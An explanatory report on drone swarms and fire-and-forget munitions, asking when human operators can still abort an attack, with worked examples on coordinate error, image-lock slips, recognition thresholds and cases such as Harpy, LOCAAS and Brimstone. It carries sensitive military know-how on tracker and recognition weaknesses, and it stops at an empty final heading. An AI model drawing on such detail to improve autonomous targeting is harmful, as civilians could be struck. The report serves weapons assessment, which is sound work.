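# Drone swarms with onboard target recognition: fire-and-forget attack and the human power to abort

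## Swarms, fire-and-forget weapons and abort controls: the basics

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most of these drones need a person to control them over a link for the whole flight. Hitting one target with one small drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these drones drift off course or crash. Armies and manufacturers have responded by automating parts of the pilot's job on the drone. Some drones can follow a target with their own camera after losing the link. A few can reportedly find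 a target unaided, and some divide an attack among several aircraft.

Some makers also supply a control for calling off an attack. The Turkish firm behind the Kargu drone, for example, advertises abort and return-home functions. An *abort* order breaks off an attack already under way. *Return home* is a flight mode that sends the drone back to its launch point or another set place. Whether either one leaves a person in charge depends on the kind of weapon and on when in the attack the order arrives.

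### Missiles, loitering munitions and one-way attack drones

An ordinary guided missile has an assigned target at launch and flies to it quickly. A *loitering munition* is an armed drone that can wait over an area before diving into a target and exploding. The Israeli Harop can stay in the air for about six hours, so its crew can launch it before anyone has found a target. A *one-way attack drone* is an armed drone that a crew sends to strike a target, usually at set coordinates, and does not expect back. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to reach a point preset by the crew, and the common versions have no camera to search for targets.

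News reports call both types "kamikaze drones", and the categories overlap. Some cruise missiles can circle for a while, and some newer one-way attack drones carry cameras and software for picking out targets.

A loitering munition can spend hours over the target area, which gives its operator time to look, have doubts and call it back. A missile crew seldom has that time. But the wait can also weaken human control, because the decision to launch is further removed from what the munition eventually hits. Its crew may know only the area and the type of target they hope to find there, while a crew that fires a missile at a ship normally knows which ship.

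### Swarm or salvo

A *swarm* is a group of drones that exchange data and divide tasks among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an essay on a Ukrainian military news site, calls even a hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes at the same time a salvo rather than a swarm. In an intermediate arrangement, drones follow a synchronized plan without communicating. They can look like a swarm from the ground, but all their coordination was done during planning.

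By that test, the Russian raids with hundreds of Shaheds are salvos. Militarnyi found no public evidence that these drones reassign targets after losses or regroup in response to what they detect, although some Russian decoys may relay communications. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike of June 2025 that sent 117 small drones against Russian bomber bases, was not a swarm attack either. Styx, a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, is closer to a swarm. Its operator defines a mission and an area, and the drones divide the scouting and attacking among themselves and adjust to losses without a separate human command for every step. The groups are still small, and twenty-five drones is near the top of the range.

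Aborting one drone's attack can have different effects in a salvo and a swarm. Each drone in a salvo has its own target, so stopping one drone spares that target. A swarm that reassigns targets when it loses a drone may assign the same target to another one, unless its software distinguishes a cancelled attack from a lost drone. An assessor therefore needs to find out whether an abort order stops only the drone or cancels the attack on its target.

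### One attack, from launch to impact

Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles along a stretch of road.

Before *launch*, the crew sets the search area and the time limit. If the drone will find its own target, the crew also loads a *target profile*, the set of sensed features that an autonomous weapon treats as a target. Someone at the factory or in the field has also set the *lost-link behaviour*, which is what the drone does when it loses contact with its operator. For some weapons, these are the last decisions a person makes. During *transit*, the drone flies to the road, and the operator can redirect it or send it home while the link holds. During the *search*, the camera sweeps the road, and an operator with a live picture can shift the search, narrow it or end it.

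*Detection* happens when the operator spots something of interest on the screen or the drone finds it using *target recognition*, which is onboard software that labels what the camera sees, such as a tank, a person or a particular face. The decision to attack is a separate, later step. If the software labels four vehicles and one is a tractor, an operator who can see the labels can reject it.

The *choice of target* singles out one of those vehicles for attack. A person can choose with an *image lock*, selecting a patch of the picture for the drone to follow. Otherwise the software chooses by matching the camera image against the target profile. The next stage is the *commit point*, after which the drone will attack unless something stops it. The *final dive* follows and usually lasts seconds. The operator can still abort some weapons during the dive but has already given up control of others.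 According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, people largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and had to give up control only at the final dive. After *impact* it is too late to abort, but the crew can assess the damage and hold back the next drone.

The commit point has to be compared with the *last abort point*, the latest moment at which a stop order still changes the outcome. If the last abort point comes later, the operator has only the time between the two to call off the attack. It can also come earlier. If the drone searches beyond radio range, the operator's last chance to send an order comes during transit, perhaps an hour before the software picks a vehicle. Even if the abort control works and the operator is free to use it, nobody can stop the attack on that vehicle, because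 nobody knows the vehicle is there while the link is still up.

Not every weapon goes through the stages in this order. With some missiles, the crew chooses an aircraft and locks the missile onto it before launch, and launch is the commit point. A one-way attack drone sent to fixed coordinates skips search and detection. The commit point therefore depends on the weapon and the mode in which the crew will use it.

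### Confirmation, veto and no human role

With *confirmation*, the drone attacks only if a person approves, while with a *veto* it attacks unless a person forbids it. Some weapons have neither, so no person takes any further part once a crew has activated them.

Confirmation and a veto differ in what happens when the operator sends nothing, whether because of distraction, doubt or jamming. A weapon that needs confirmation then does not attack, while a weapon subject only to a veto goes ahead. Even if both systems have identical screens and "abort" buttons, the operator with a veto needs a working link, a correct understanding of the situation and enough time to save a wrongly chosen target. A weapon can also use both in turn, with the operator first approving the attack and then, after the drone commits, still able to cancel it until the last abort point.

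The usual names for these arrangements are human in, on and out of the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses a definition of "in the loop" from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, under which weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. "On the loop" generally means that a person oversees an otherwise automated process, and "off" or "out of" the loop means that no person is involved. The three terms roughly correspond to confirmation, veto and no human role.

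The match is only rough because official usage depends on who selected the target, not on whether anyone can stop the attack. The main American policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and includes fire-and-forget missiles in that category. The same label therefore covers a weapon whose operator watches live video and gives final approval, and one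 whose operator picks a target, fires, and then cannot stop the attack.

A weapon with an abort control can still be autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense counts "operator-supervised" weapons, which people can override, as a kind of autonomous weapon. If a seller is asked whether a weapon is autonomous, "an operator can always abort" does not answer the question.

The idea of a human on the loop was applied earlier to defensive guns and missile batteries. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx ship-defence gun and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems among weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used "on the loop" for weapons that have to fire faster than a person can react. In such cases, according to Popular Science's *Think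 Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think*, the human can stop future firing. A supervisor who switches off a gun after a bad burst prevents the next burst but cannot recall the bullets already fired. An attack drone is itself the munition, so a veto has to reach it in flight. Stopping only the next launch does not protect the person or vehicle it is already diving at.

A weapon can also move between the categories when its settings or orders change. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can run the whole mission by itself. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described a confirmation step: once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. The same drone could go to another customer, or to the same customer in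 a harder war, with that confirmation step changed to a veto. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the brochure alone which kind of control the operator will have.

DiNapoli argues that the loop idea has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex. The argument has some merit for swarms, since one officer may confirm a mission, hold a veto over some of the strikes and have no part in others. The questions behind the labels are still useful if asked about each stage separately, such as whether a drone at the commit point needs approval to strike or will strike unless a human aborts. American policy does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists that supposed requirement among the myths about the policy.

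### Three properties that people confuse

*Fire-and-forget* means that the weapon needs no further guidance from the operator after launch or lock. A weapon can need no guidance, pick its own target or be impossible to call back, and any one of these properties can occur without the others. People often take the term to imply the second or third. The phrase "fire, forget and find", which UN investigators applied to weapons in Libya, makes this confusion easier because it combines the first two.

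| Weapon | Needs no guidance after launch? | Chooses its own target? | Cannot be recalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flying to coordinates that its crew entered, with a radio link that still carries an abort order | Yes | No, the crew chose | No, the crew can call it off |
| Drone that a pilot must fly to the area, where software picks one vehicle and the pilot can still pull away | No, it needs a pilot | Yes | No, the pilot can break off |
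| Wire-guided missile that a gunner steers onto a target of the gunner's choosing | No, it needs a gunner | No, the gunner chose | Yes, it will not come back |

The drones in the table are possible arrangements rather than particular products. The wire-guided missile is an old and common type, and it shows the difference between recalling a weapon and steering it off target. A gunner who sees a child run into view can steer the missile into an empty field, if there is one, but cannot keep the warhead from coming down somewhere.

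Real weapons mostly combine these properties. The AIM-120, an air-to-air missile with its own radar seeker, needs no guidance after launch and does not come back. Lipton (2023), in the *New York Times*, reports that such homing munitions generally cannot be recalled, and quotes the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre comparing them to a police dog set on a suspect. A person still chooses the target of these munitions. The Israeli Harpy, a drone in service since the early 1990s, instead detects radar emissions and attacks their source, so its crew need not choose a particular radar. Russia's V2U reportedly does something similar with a camera and AI software, but it is unclear how well this works. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, yet calls the V2U fully autonomous in the same passage.

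Whether a weapon "chooses its own target" can depend on what else is nearby. The U.S. Department of Defense treats some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If only one ship is in view, the crew has chosen the target, but if a second ship is there too, the same missile's seeker may determine which one is attacked.

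Time has a similar effect. Under the American definition, an operator can select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but choosing a general class, such as one model of tank, does not count as selection. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks presumed to belong to the formation, it is doubtful that the operator's original choice still covers them. A civilian tractor or an enemy ambulance that had since driven into the area would pose a harder problem than tanks that had moved only a short way.

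### What an assessor has to ask

The questions below are ordered because an early answer can make later questions irrelevant. If no stop order can reach the drone, the time available to send one hardly matters, and human control depends entirely on what the crew decided before the link went down.

1. **Who fixed the target?** A person may have picked this vehicle, or these coordinates, or only a description that software later matched to something on the road.
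2. **Can a stop order arrive?** It has to get through to every drone that might carry out the attack, including any that would take over from the one the operator stopped.
3. **Is there time?** The available time runs from the commit point to the last abort point, and the operator's own noticing and deciding use up part of it.
4. **Does anyone know to send it?** Somebody has to see what the drone has chosen and recognise it as a mistake.
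5. **What does the drone then do?** After an abort it might circle and pick another target, fly home with a live warhead or destroy itself. Its lost-link behaviour needs the same scrutiny, since that takes over when no order comes through.
6. **What do the rules demand?** The law of war and national policy set duties for the people who build, approve and launch these weapons, and a reviewer can test a weapon against those duties only after establishing what its operator can in fact stop.

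## Coordinates and locked images: when a person has picked the target

A person can choose a drone's target in two ways before giving up control. The crew can enter coordinates for the drone to fly to, or the operator can mark something in the drone's video for it to follow with an image lock. The drone then heads for a location or a patch of the video image, which is not quite the same as the truck or building the person had in mind. By the time the drone hits, that location or patch may no longer correspond to the intended target.

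### Sending a drone to coordinates

Someone first has to locate the target. A scout with a laser rangefinder can measure the distance and compass bearing to the target and add them to the scout's own position. An analyst can instead match a frame of drone video to a satellite image. Either method leaves some *target location error*, the gap between the target's true position and the coordinates that reach the crew. If the compass is one degree off and every other measurement is perfect, the coordinates will be about 35 metres to one side of a target 2 kilometres from the scout, and about 70 metres to one side at 4 kilometres.

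The drone adds its own navigation error, which may be about five metres with good satellite signals. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 35 metres and 5 metres give a total of about 35.4 metres, and a better satellite receiver would barely reduce this crew's error. The maker's accuracy figure can only cover the drone's part of the error, so a reviewer has to ask separately where the coordinates will come from.

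Navigation gets much worse when jamming blocks satellite signals. The drone can fall back on inertial navigation, which uses measurements of its accelerations and turns to estimate how far it has travelled since its last known position. Small measurement errors accumulate, and a constant error *b* in acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity gives about 18 metres after one minute and nearly 1.8 kilometres after ten. Some drones correct this drift by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, but this works poorly over water, fresh snow or uniform fields. False satellite signals can be worse than none, because they can shift the drone's estimate of its position while the navigation system still appears to be working normally.

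Sellers' claims can blur the distinction between these problems. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de, covers more than 5,000 long-range attack drones that the German-American company Auterion and its Ukrainian partner Airlogix are building near Munich for Ukraine. According to the report, AI makes the drones immune to jamming. That could mean they navigate without satellites, complete an attack without a radio link, or both. A drone that can navigate under jamming may still be unable to receive an abort order.

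A drone sent to fixed coordinates will miss a target that has left, even if it navigates perfectly. Suppose a crew learns that an ammunition truck is parked beside a barn and launches a drone that needs ten minutes to get there. One minute after launch, the truck drives off at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres a second. Nine minutes later, the drone hits the spot beside the barn, perhaps to within five metres, but the truck has driven 6 kilometres. The truck would also escape if it left much later. It would be about 670 metres away if it left a minute before impact, and 110 metres away if it left ten seconds before.

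Meanwhile, a farmer may have parked a tractor where the truck stood, or neighbours may have come out to look at the tracks. The drone still flies to the same point, because it has no information about what is there. If it has a camera and a working link, the operator may see the tractor in time to abort.

At impact, the information is also older than the ten minutes of flight. If the scout saw the truck 15 minutes before launch, and the report had to pass through a headquarters, the sighting will be 25 minutes old when the weapon hits. This total age is the useful number, but descriptions of the weapon seldom include it because it depends on the whole chain from scout to crew.

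The human has decided that this place is worth hitting at about this time, based on what somebody last saw there. That judgment stays fairly reliable for a bridge or a fuel depot, but it soon goes out of date for vehicles because they can drive away. Even a building may have new occupants. Displaced families can move into an empty barracks within a day, and the people in the street outside change by the minute.

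### Following a patch of the picture

With an image lock, the map position matters much less. The operator watches the video, places a marker or draws a box on the target, and confirms the choice. The software stores the appearance of that patch, either as a raw pattern of light and dark or as a more abstract description from a neural network. In each new frame, it searches the area around the patch's last position for the best match. It then measures how far the match lies from the centre of the picture and turns that distance into a steering correction. Repeating this dozens of times a second keeps the drone pointed at a moving truck.

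The patch may contain very little detail at first. At 200 metres, a camera with a picture 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 230 metres across, so a seven-metre tank spans roughly 19 pixels. At a kilometre, the tank spans about four. Enlarging the picture on the operator's display adds no information. An operator who locks early in case the link is lost therefore does so when the object is hardest to identify.

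The picture then changes quickly. As the drone closes from 200 metres to 25 metres, the target grows eightfold on the screen, and it may turn, throw up dust or pass into shadow. A tracker that compared every frame with the original patch would soon fail to find a match, so trackers usually update the stored patch. Each update risks mixing in a little more of the background, because a box around a truck nearly always includes some road or hedge.

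Tracking often starts to slip to another object this way. Suppose the truck passes behind a parked bus. For half a second the best match near the expected position is mostly bus, so the software updates the stored patch to match, and when the truck comes out on the far side the drone is following the bus. The same can happen when two similar vehicles cross paths, even if nothing blocks the view, or when smoke hides the target but not a burnt-out wreck beside it.

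A slipped lock is more dangerous than a lost one. When the match score falls too low, the software can detect that it has lost the target, and the designer can decide what the drone should do next. After a slip, the score may be excellent because the updated picture now shows the bus. Some systems also use target recognition to check that the patch still looks like a truck, which would detect a slip to the bus but not to another truck.

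When a person locks a drone onto an image, they decide that this particular object, as it appears on the screen at that moment, should be hit. That decision is usually more recent and more specific than one based on coordinates. But the lock also follows the object into new surroundings. In ten seconds a truck can travel 110 metres, from an open road to the forecourt of a petrol station, and a drone that is tracking it properly will follow. The crew may also have abandoned the truck or tried to surrender. The tracker can't distinguish a crewed truck from an abandoned one, and if the link is down by then, nobody can send it that information.

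### One button and five drones

The clearest public example of a group of drones using an image lock is a demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, which makes software and onboard computers for drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an August 2026 Bloomberg article, reports that the target was a working British tank from the Cold War that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought online for a little over $100,000.

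Five small quadcopters took off from a field and formed a V. Their operator enlarged the video from the lead drone, selected five groups of pixels on a tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. From then on the drones flew themselves. Each tracked its own group of pixels and would have kept tracking it if the tank had moved. They crossed the last 200 metres and struck the side of the tank one after another. The drones carried chalk charges instead of explosives, so the tank survived, though one drone caught fire.

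Here a person chose one tank, in plain view, and five points on it, which is about as specific as a human choice could be. That would make the weapon semi-autonomous by the Department of Defense's definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether the operator could have intervened afterwards. InternetUA compares the drones to missiles that nobody can divert, but a journalist's comparison is weak evidence about software. A reviewer would need to see someone send a stop order during those 200 metres.

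The demonstration also shows how one decision can cover several weapons. The operator marked all five points in one drone's picture, although the other four drones approached from slightly different positions. The system therefore had to transfer each mark into another camera's view or convert it into a position the other drones could use. A mistake here could send a drone to the wrong object while the operator's screen showed five correct marks. Marking five points on vehicles in a crowded car park would be a much better test, because the tank stood alone in a cornfield with little else to hit.

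In January 2026 Auterion had tried something similar with live explosives at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. According to Auterion (2026), a single operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets at the same time. InternetUA reports that the targets were inflatable tanks. The test shows that the coordination worked on a range, but it is little evidence of how the drones would perform in smoke, among moving traffic or against a crew that shoots back.

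The company's claims about Ukraine are larger and harder to check. Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion technology had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes there, and that drones with a newer version had carried out hundreds of strikes using automatic target recognition. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said he could not comment. Most of the 6,000 were therefore presumably attacks in which a person picked the target and the drone flew the final stretch. InternetUA reports that Auterion's drones in Ukraine act alone, so these were not swarm attacks. The strike count also doesn't give a success rate, which would require someone outside the company to count all the launches, including those in which the drone lost its lock on the target.

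The method is spreading. *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, describes a $100 million contract to fit Auterion's final guidance to 50,000 Shrike drones from the Ukrainian maker SkyFall. The guidance is meant to keep the drone on its target after jamming cuts off satellite navigation or the radio link. hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in November to set up a joint venture to build Shrikes in Germany.

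A swarm can take over more of the attack while a person still chooses the target. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, quotes a Ukrainian officer on the software from Swarmer: "You set the target and they do the rest." The rest includes which drone attacks first and when, so the officer does not choose the moment of impact, which determines who else is at the target.

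### What "fire-and-forget" has meant in practice

Soldiers and arms makers called missiles "fire-and-forget" long before anyone applied the term to small drones, and it covers some quite different arrangements.

With *lock-on before launch*, the missile's own sensor, called the seeker, fixes on the target while the missile is still on the aircraft or launcher. The crew can check the lock before firing. As with an image lock, a person has chosen the object, but the seeker may lose it or slip to another.

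With *lock-on after launch*, the missile flies towards an expected location before switching on its seeker. The crew may have chosen a particular truck, but in practice they give the missile a place to search. The Department of Defense calls the area in which the seeker can pick up a target its "acquisition basket". If the basket is 500 metres wide and centred on the truck's last known position, the truck can drive out of it in about 22 seconds at 40 km/h, and another vehicle can drive in just as fast. The United States classes such a missile as semi-autonomous on the condition that crews try to keep other targets out of the seeker's view. It sets no minimum probability that they will succeed, so two crews could both meet the condition with very different chances of hitting an unintended target.

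Under the third meaning, the crew need not even have chosen a particular object. The histories of three weapons show how far designers took this idea and how some of their customers reacted.

#### Harpy

*HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises the radar-hunting drone as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". IAI says crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* advertises missions of up to nine hours, even without satellite navigation.

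A person using the Harpy decides to attack radars of a certain kind in a certain area, and may make that decision nine hours before impact. In that time, friendly troops may bring their own radar into the area, or an enemy unit may park its radar next to a hospital. Just Security describes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. "Fire and forget" in the Harpy's brochure therefore means something different from the same words in the Department of Defense's definition of *semi*-autonomous weapons, where an operator has selected the targets.

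IAI now also sells a smaller version with a larger role for the operator. The Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar-seeking sensor, and IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "Abort and re-attack capabilities" alongside automatic search and engagement. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes a company statement that operators keep control up to the last moment and can stop the attack at any stage. This is a seller's promise, not evidence that military customers had rejected the original Harpy, which is still on sale.

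#### LOCAAS

The US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was an experimental jet-powered munition weighing about 45 kilograms. According to Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006), it would circle over an area for about 30 minutes at 230 metres. It scanned the ground with a laser radar, compared the shapes below with a stored signature, and attacked what matched. The crew chose the area and the type of target. In March 2003, LOCAAS completed its first full test, finding and destroying a target by itself.

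Designers saw early on that searching a wide area gives the software many chances to mistake something harmless for a target. *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, a programme slide reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists advanced recognition algorithms as necessary to limit such false alarms.

After that successful test, planners added a person to the loop. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* attributes the change to Air Force questions about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting. In the next phase, worth $13 million, the munition was to send its targeting information to a ground station over a two-way link before attacking. The programme's manager, Jack Cocchiarella, put it more mildly, saying that after some discussion the Air Force had shown interest in what a link could offer for wide-area munitions "and related rules of engagement". Aviation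 Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the project's future might depend on the change, although LOCAAS was by then the service's top priority in armament development.

The common account of LOCAAS, that the military was unwilling to accept a fully autonomous attack, is fairly well supported. Flight International describes doubts about whether the targeting worked well enough, and Parsch adds that attack without any option for an operator to intervene was undesirable in many tactical situations. Neither reports a decision that a machine should never choose a target. Aerospace News reports that in a later test an operator redirected the munition in flight towards a moving vehicle, an ability a commander might want for purely military reasons. The programme was eventually cancelled, so neither version was used in war.

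#### Brimstone

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile fired mainly from aircraft. Its designers built it to attack Cold War tank columns, with a radar that could find vehicles without help from the crew. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) describes how crews used it a year after it entered service. They entered the target's latitude, longitude and altitude, the points at which the missile should start and stop searching, and a point at which it should destroy itself if it had found nothing. Mulholland's diagram marks the aimpoint and the target's actual position separately, with the search area covering the gap. The radar thus made up for errors in the target's location, but it also let the missile select among whatever vehicles were inside the search area.

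Crews could fire three or six missiles at a column and have each one attack a different vehicle, based on the vehicle's place in the line. A person chose the column, and the order of release determined which vehicle each missile attacked. The Royal Air Force had fired 22 missiles in trials, and 21 hit. That hit rate does not show whether the radar could have told an army truck from a school bus.

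In Afghanistan this became the main objection. *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a 2012 trade article from Defense Media Network, explains that a bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents looked much the same on the missile's radar. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, and fire-and-forget use was no longer acceptable. The British added a second seeker that follows laser light reflected from the target. A person has to keep the laser spot on the target until the missile hits, and can move the spot if a child runs into view. The modified missile entered service in 2008.

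CSIS also reports an urgent request in 2007 for the laser seeker, but it relies on the same trade article, so it doesn't independently confirm this account. *Brimstone* (2018), published by the manufacturer MBDA, gives some independent support. It says that the operator-in-the-loop capability is there "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The evidence supports the claim that rules of engagement drove the change, but it comes from a trade publication and a seller, not from the rules themselves.

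The objection also applied to targets chosen by a person. Brimstone already had a direct mode in which, according to CSIS, the pilot designated the target before release. Even this mode would not have met rules that required somebody to watch until impact, because the pilot's choice could become outdated during the flight.

Brimstone kept its radar mode after the laser was added. In September 2011, after NATO found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya, British Tornados fired some two dozen Brimstones in a single mission, with radar guiding each missile to a separate target. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning. It was the first combat use of the salvo technique that the missile's designers had planned for. MBDA's *BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes, so a force that buys the missile today gets the mode that the rules in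 Afghanistan prohibited as well as the one they required.

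## Object and face recognition: when the machine picks the target

With an image lock, a person picks the object and the software only follows it, whereas target recognition lets the software pick the object too. The crew loads a target profile, such as "armoured vehicle" or one man's face, and the drone attacks something that matches. The crew may never see the target, so a great deal depends on how often the software is right, which varies with where the crew uses it.

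### From training pictures to a target

Developers begin with thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and given each box a *class*, such as tank, truck or radar vehicle. A neural network predicts boxes and classes for the same pictures, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the human labels. Nobody gives the network a description of a tank, so it relies on whatever patterns separate the labelled tanks from everything else in the pictures, which may include the churned mud behind them. Developers can train a network to recognise any class they have enough pictures of. According to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was looking for propane tanks.

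In flight, the network processes the video frame by frame. For each possible object it produces a box, a class label and a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a set *threshold* and merges overlapping boxes around the same object. The network can miss a tank, or it can box a tractor correctly but label it a tank. A network trained on three classes can only give one of those three labels or none, so it has no label for an ambulance unless "ambulance" was one of the three.

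A confidence score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the label is right. Developers can adjust the scores to roughly match how often the labels are right, but the adjustment holds only for pictures like the ones they used. The network may still give a high score to a vehicle unlike anything in its training data.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose a drone searches a district where it will pass 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy armour and 980 are tractors, buses, lorries and cars. With invented but reasonable error rates, three settings of the same software might give these results:

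| Threshold | Enemy vehicles found, of 20 | Other vehicles marked as targets, of 980 | Share of marked vehicles that are enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Even at the strictest setting, one in three marked vehicles is harmless, because harmless vehicles outnumber the enemy's by 49 to one. If the crew sent the drone against a column of 20 tanks with five civilian cars nearby, the loosest setting would find 18 tanks and wrongly mark an average of 0.25 cars. The software and its error rates would be the same in both places. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a seller's results on a range full of tanks about how reliable the drone's markings would be in a farming district.

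The two mistakes also harm different people. The crew loses a drone if the software misses a tank, but a farmer may die if it picks a false target. A unit whose drones keep coming down without finding a target has a strong reason to lower the threshold, so a reviewer should ask who can change it in the field and whether anybody records the change.

Developers usually summarise a detector's performance as *mean average precision*. Precision is the share of marked objects that really are targets, as in the last column of the table, and it is averaged over many thresholds and all the classes. The average is useful for comparing two networks, but a weapon uses one threshold, and the average can hide poor performance at that threshold or for the one class that matters.

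Most systems check more than one frame before identifying a target. At 30 frames a second, a ten-minute search produces 18,000 frames, so even an error that is very rare in any single frame would occur on many flights. Requiring several frames to agree removes errors caused by brief changes in light. It helps much less when a tractor looks like a tank from one side, because thirty frames taken within one second from almost the same angle add little information to the first.

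### Snow, cages and unfamiliar trucks

Performance falls when the battlefield differs from the training pictures. A network trained on dark vehicles in green fields may have to recognize whitewashed ones on snow. Crews change the outline of their tanks by welding on cages and metal sheets to protect against drones, and armies also use civilian vans. Smoke, low sun or a steeper camera angle can also reduce performance, and thermal images are so different that developers need separate training data for them.

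Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025), considers this the main difficulty. A drone without a link must decide whether to strike using only the data on board, while conditions on the ground keep changing. Ukraine's answer, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, is to use small networks that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. CSIS also reports that onboard recognition lets drones lock onto targets up to 2 kilometres away. With the ordinary wide-angle camera from the image-lock example, a seven-metre tank at that distance would be two pixels long. A lock at that range therefore needs a much longer lens or a finer sensor, and even then the label may depend on few pixels.

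Quick retraining helps drones adapt to what units see in the field, but it makes the weapon harder to approve. The Swedish company Scaleout sells software that sends updated networks to individual drones or whole swarms without manual work. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that each ground station can train on what its own battalion has seen and share the resulting changes with the others, so that one unit's encounter with new camouflage helps them all. A unit's mistakes could presumably spread the same way, for instance if its staff labelled every vehicle they had struck as military. The network in use may also differ from the one a reviewer tested months earlier. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout and a partner, AI Verse, also plan to train on computer-generated pictures. These can supply missing seasons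 or camera angles, but only if somebody thinks to generate them.

More training data can't settle some questions. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so correctly recognising a tank does not establish whose it is. Armies also use armoured carriers as ambulances. If the red cross is covered in mud or faces away from the camera, the software can identify the vehicle model correctly and still send the drone at the wounded.

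### What tests from the air have measured

Makers publish few figures on how often their software picks the wrong object. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes drone swarms, programmed by Australian, American and British soldiers, picking out targets among woodland on Salisbury Plain in England. One drone operator called the system "pretty simple AI software". This is good evidence that ordinary soldiers can now set up such a search, but the department doesn't say how often the drones mistook bushes or farm vehicles for targets.

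Scaleout has published more numbers than most companies. It tested its system in Karlskoga, Sweden, at minus 18 degrees, on three classes of vehicle: a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software took about 30 milliseconds to process a frame, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres. Its estimates of a target's position were off by 0.5 to 5 percent in single frames and settled to within 1 or 2 metres when averaged over many frames.

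All of these figures concern speed and position. Scaleout doesn't report how often its models miss vehicles or detect ones that aren't there, although it acknowledges that heavy fog "challenged" them. Its position estimates also depend on identifying the vehicle correctly, because the software works out distance by comparing an object's size in the picture with the known size of its class. If it mistakes an 8-metre lorry for a 12-metre launcher, it will place the lorry 50% farther away than it is. The position error should shrink as the drone approaches, but the drone would still be heading for the wrong vehicle.

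To pick one target from several, Scaleout's software scores every current detection with a weighted formula and passes the highest scorer to the steering system. The company does not publish the formula, but any such formula has to weigh a target's value against the certainty that it is there. Suppose a radar vehicle is worth 10 points and a lorry 3, and the software multiplies the points by confidence. A doubtful radar vehicle at 0.4 then scores 4.0 and beats a near-certain lorry at 0.95, which scores 2.85. With this kind of scoring, drones attack valuable classes of target on weak evidence unless the software also requires a minimum confidence.

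The ranking also changes during flight. If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without an operator's input. Someone who checked the top-ranked target ten seconds ago and found it acceptable may not have checked the one the drone will attack.

### The Swedish strike test

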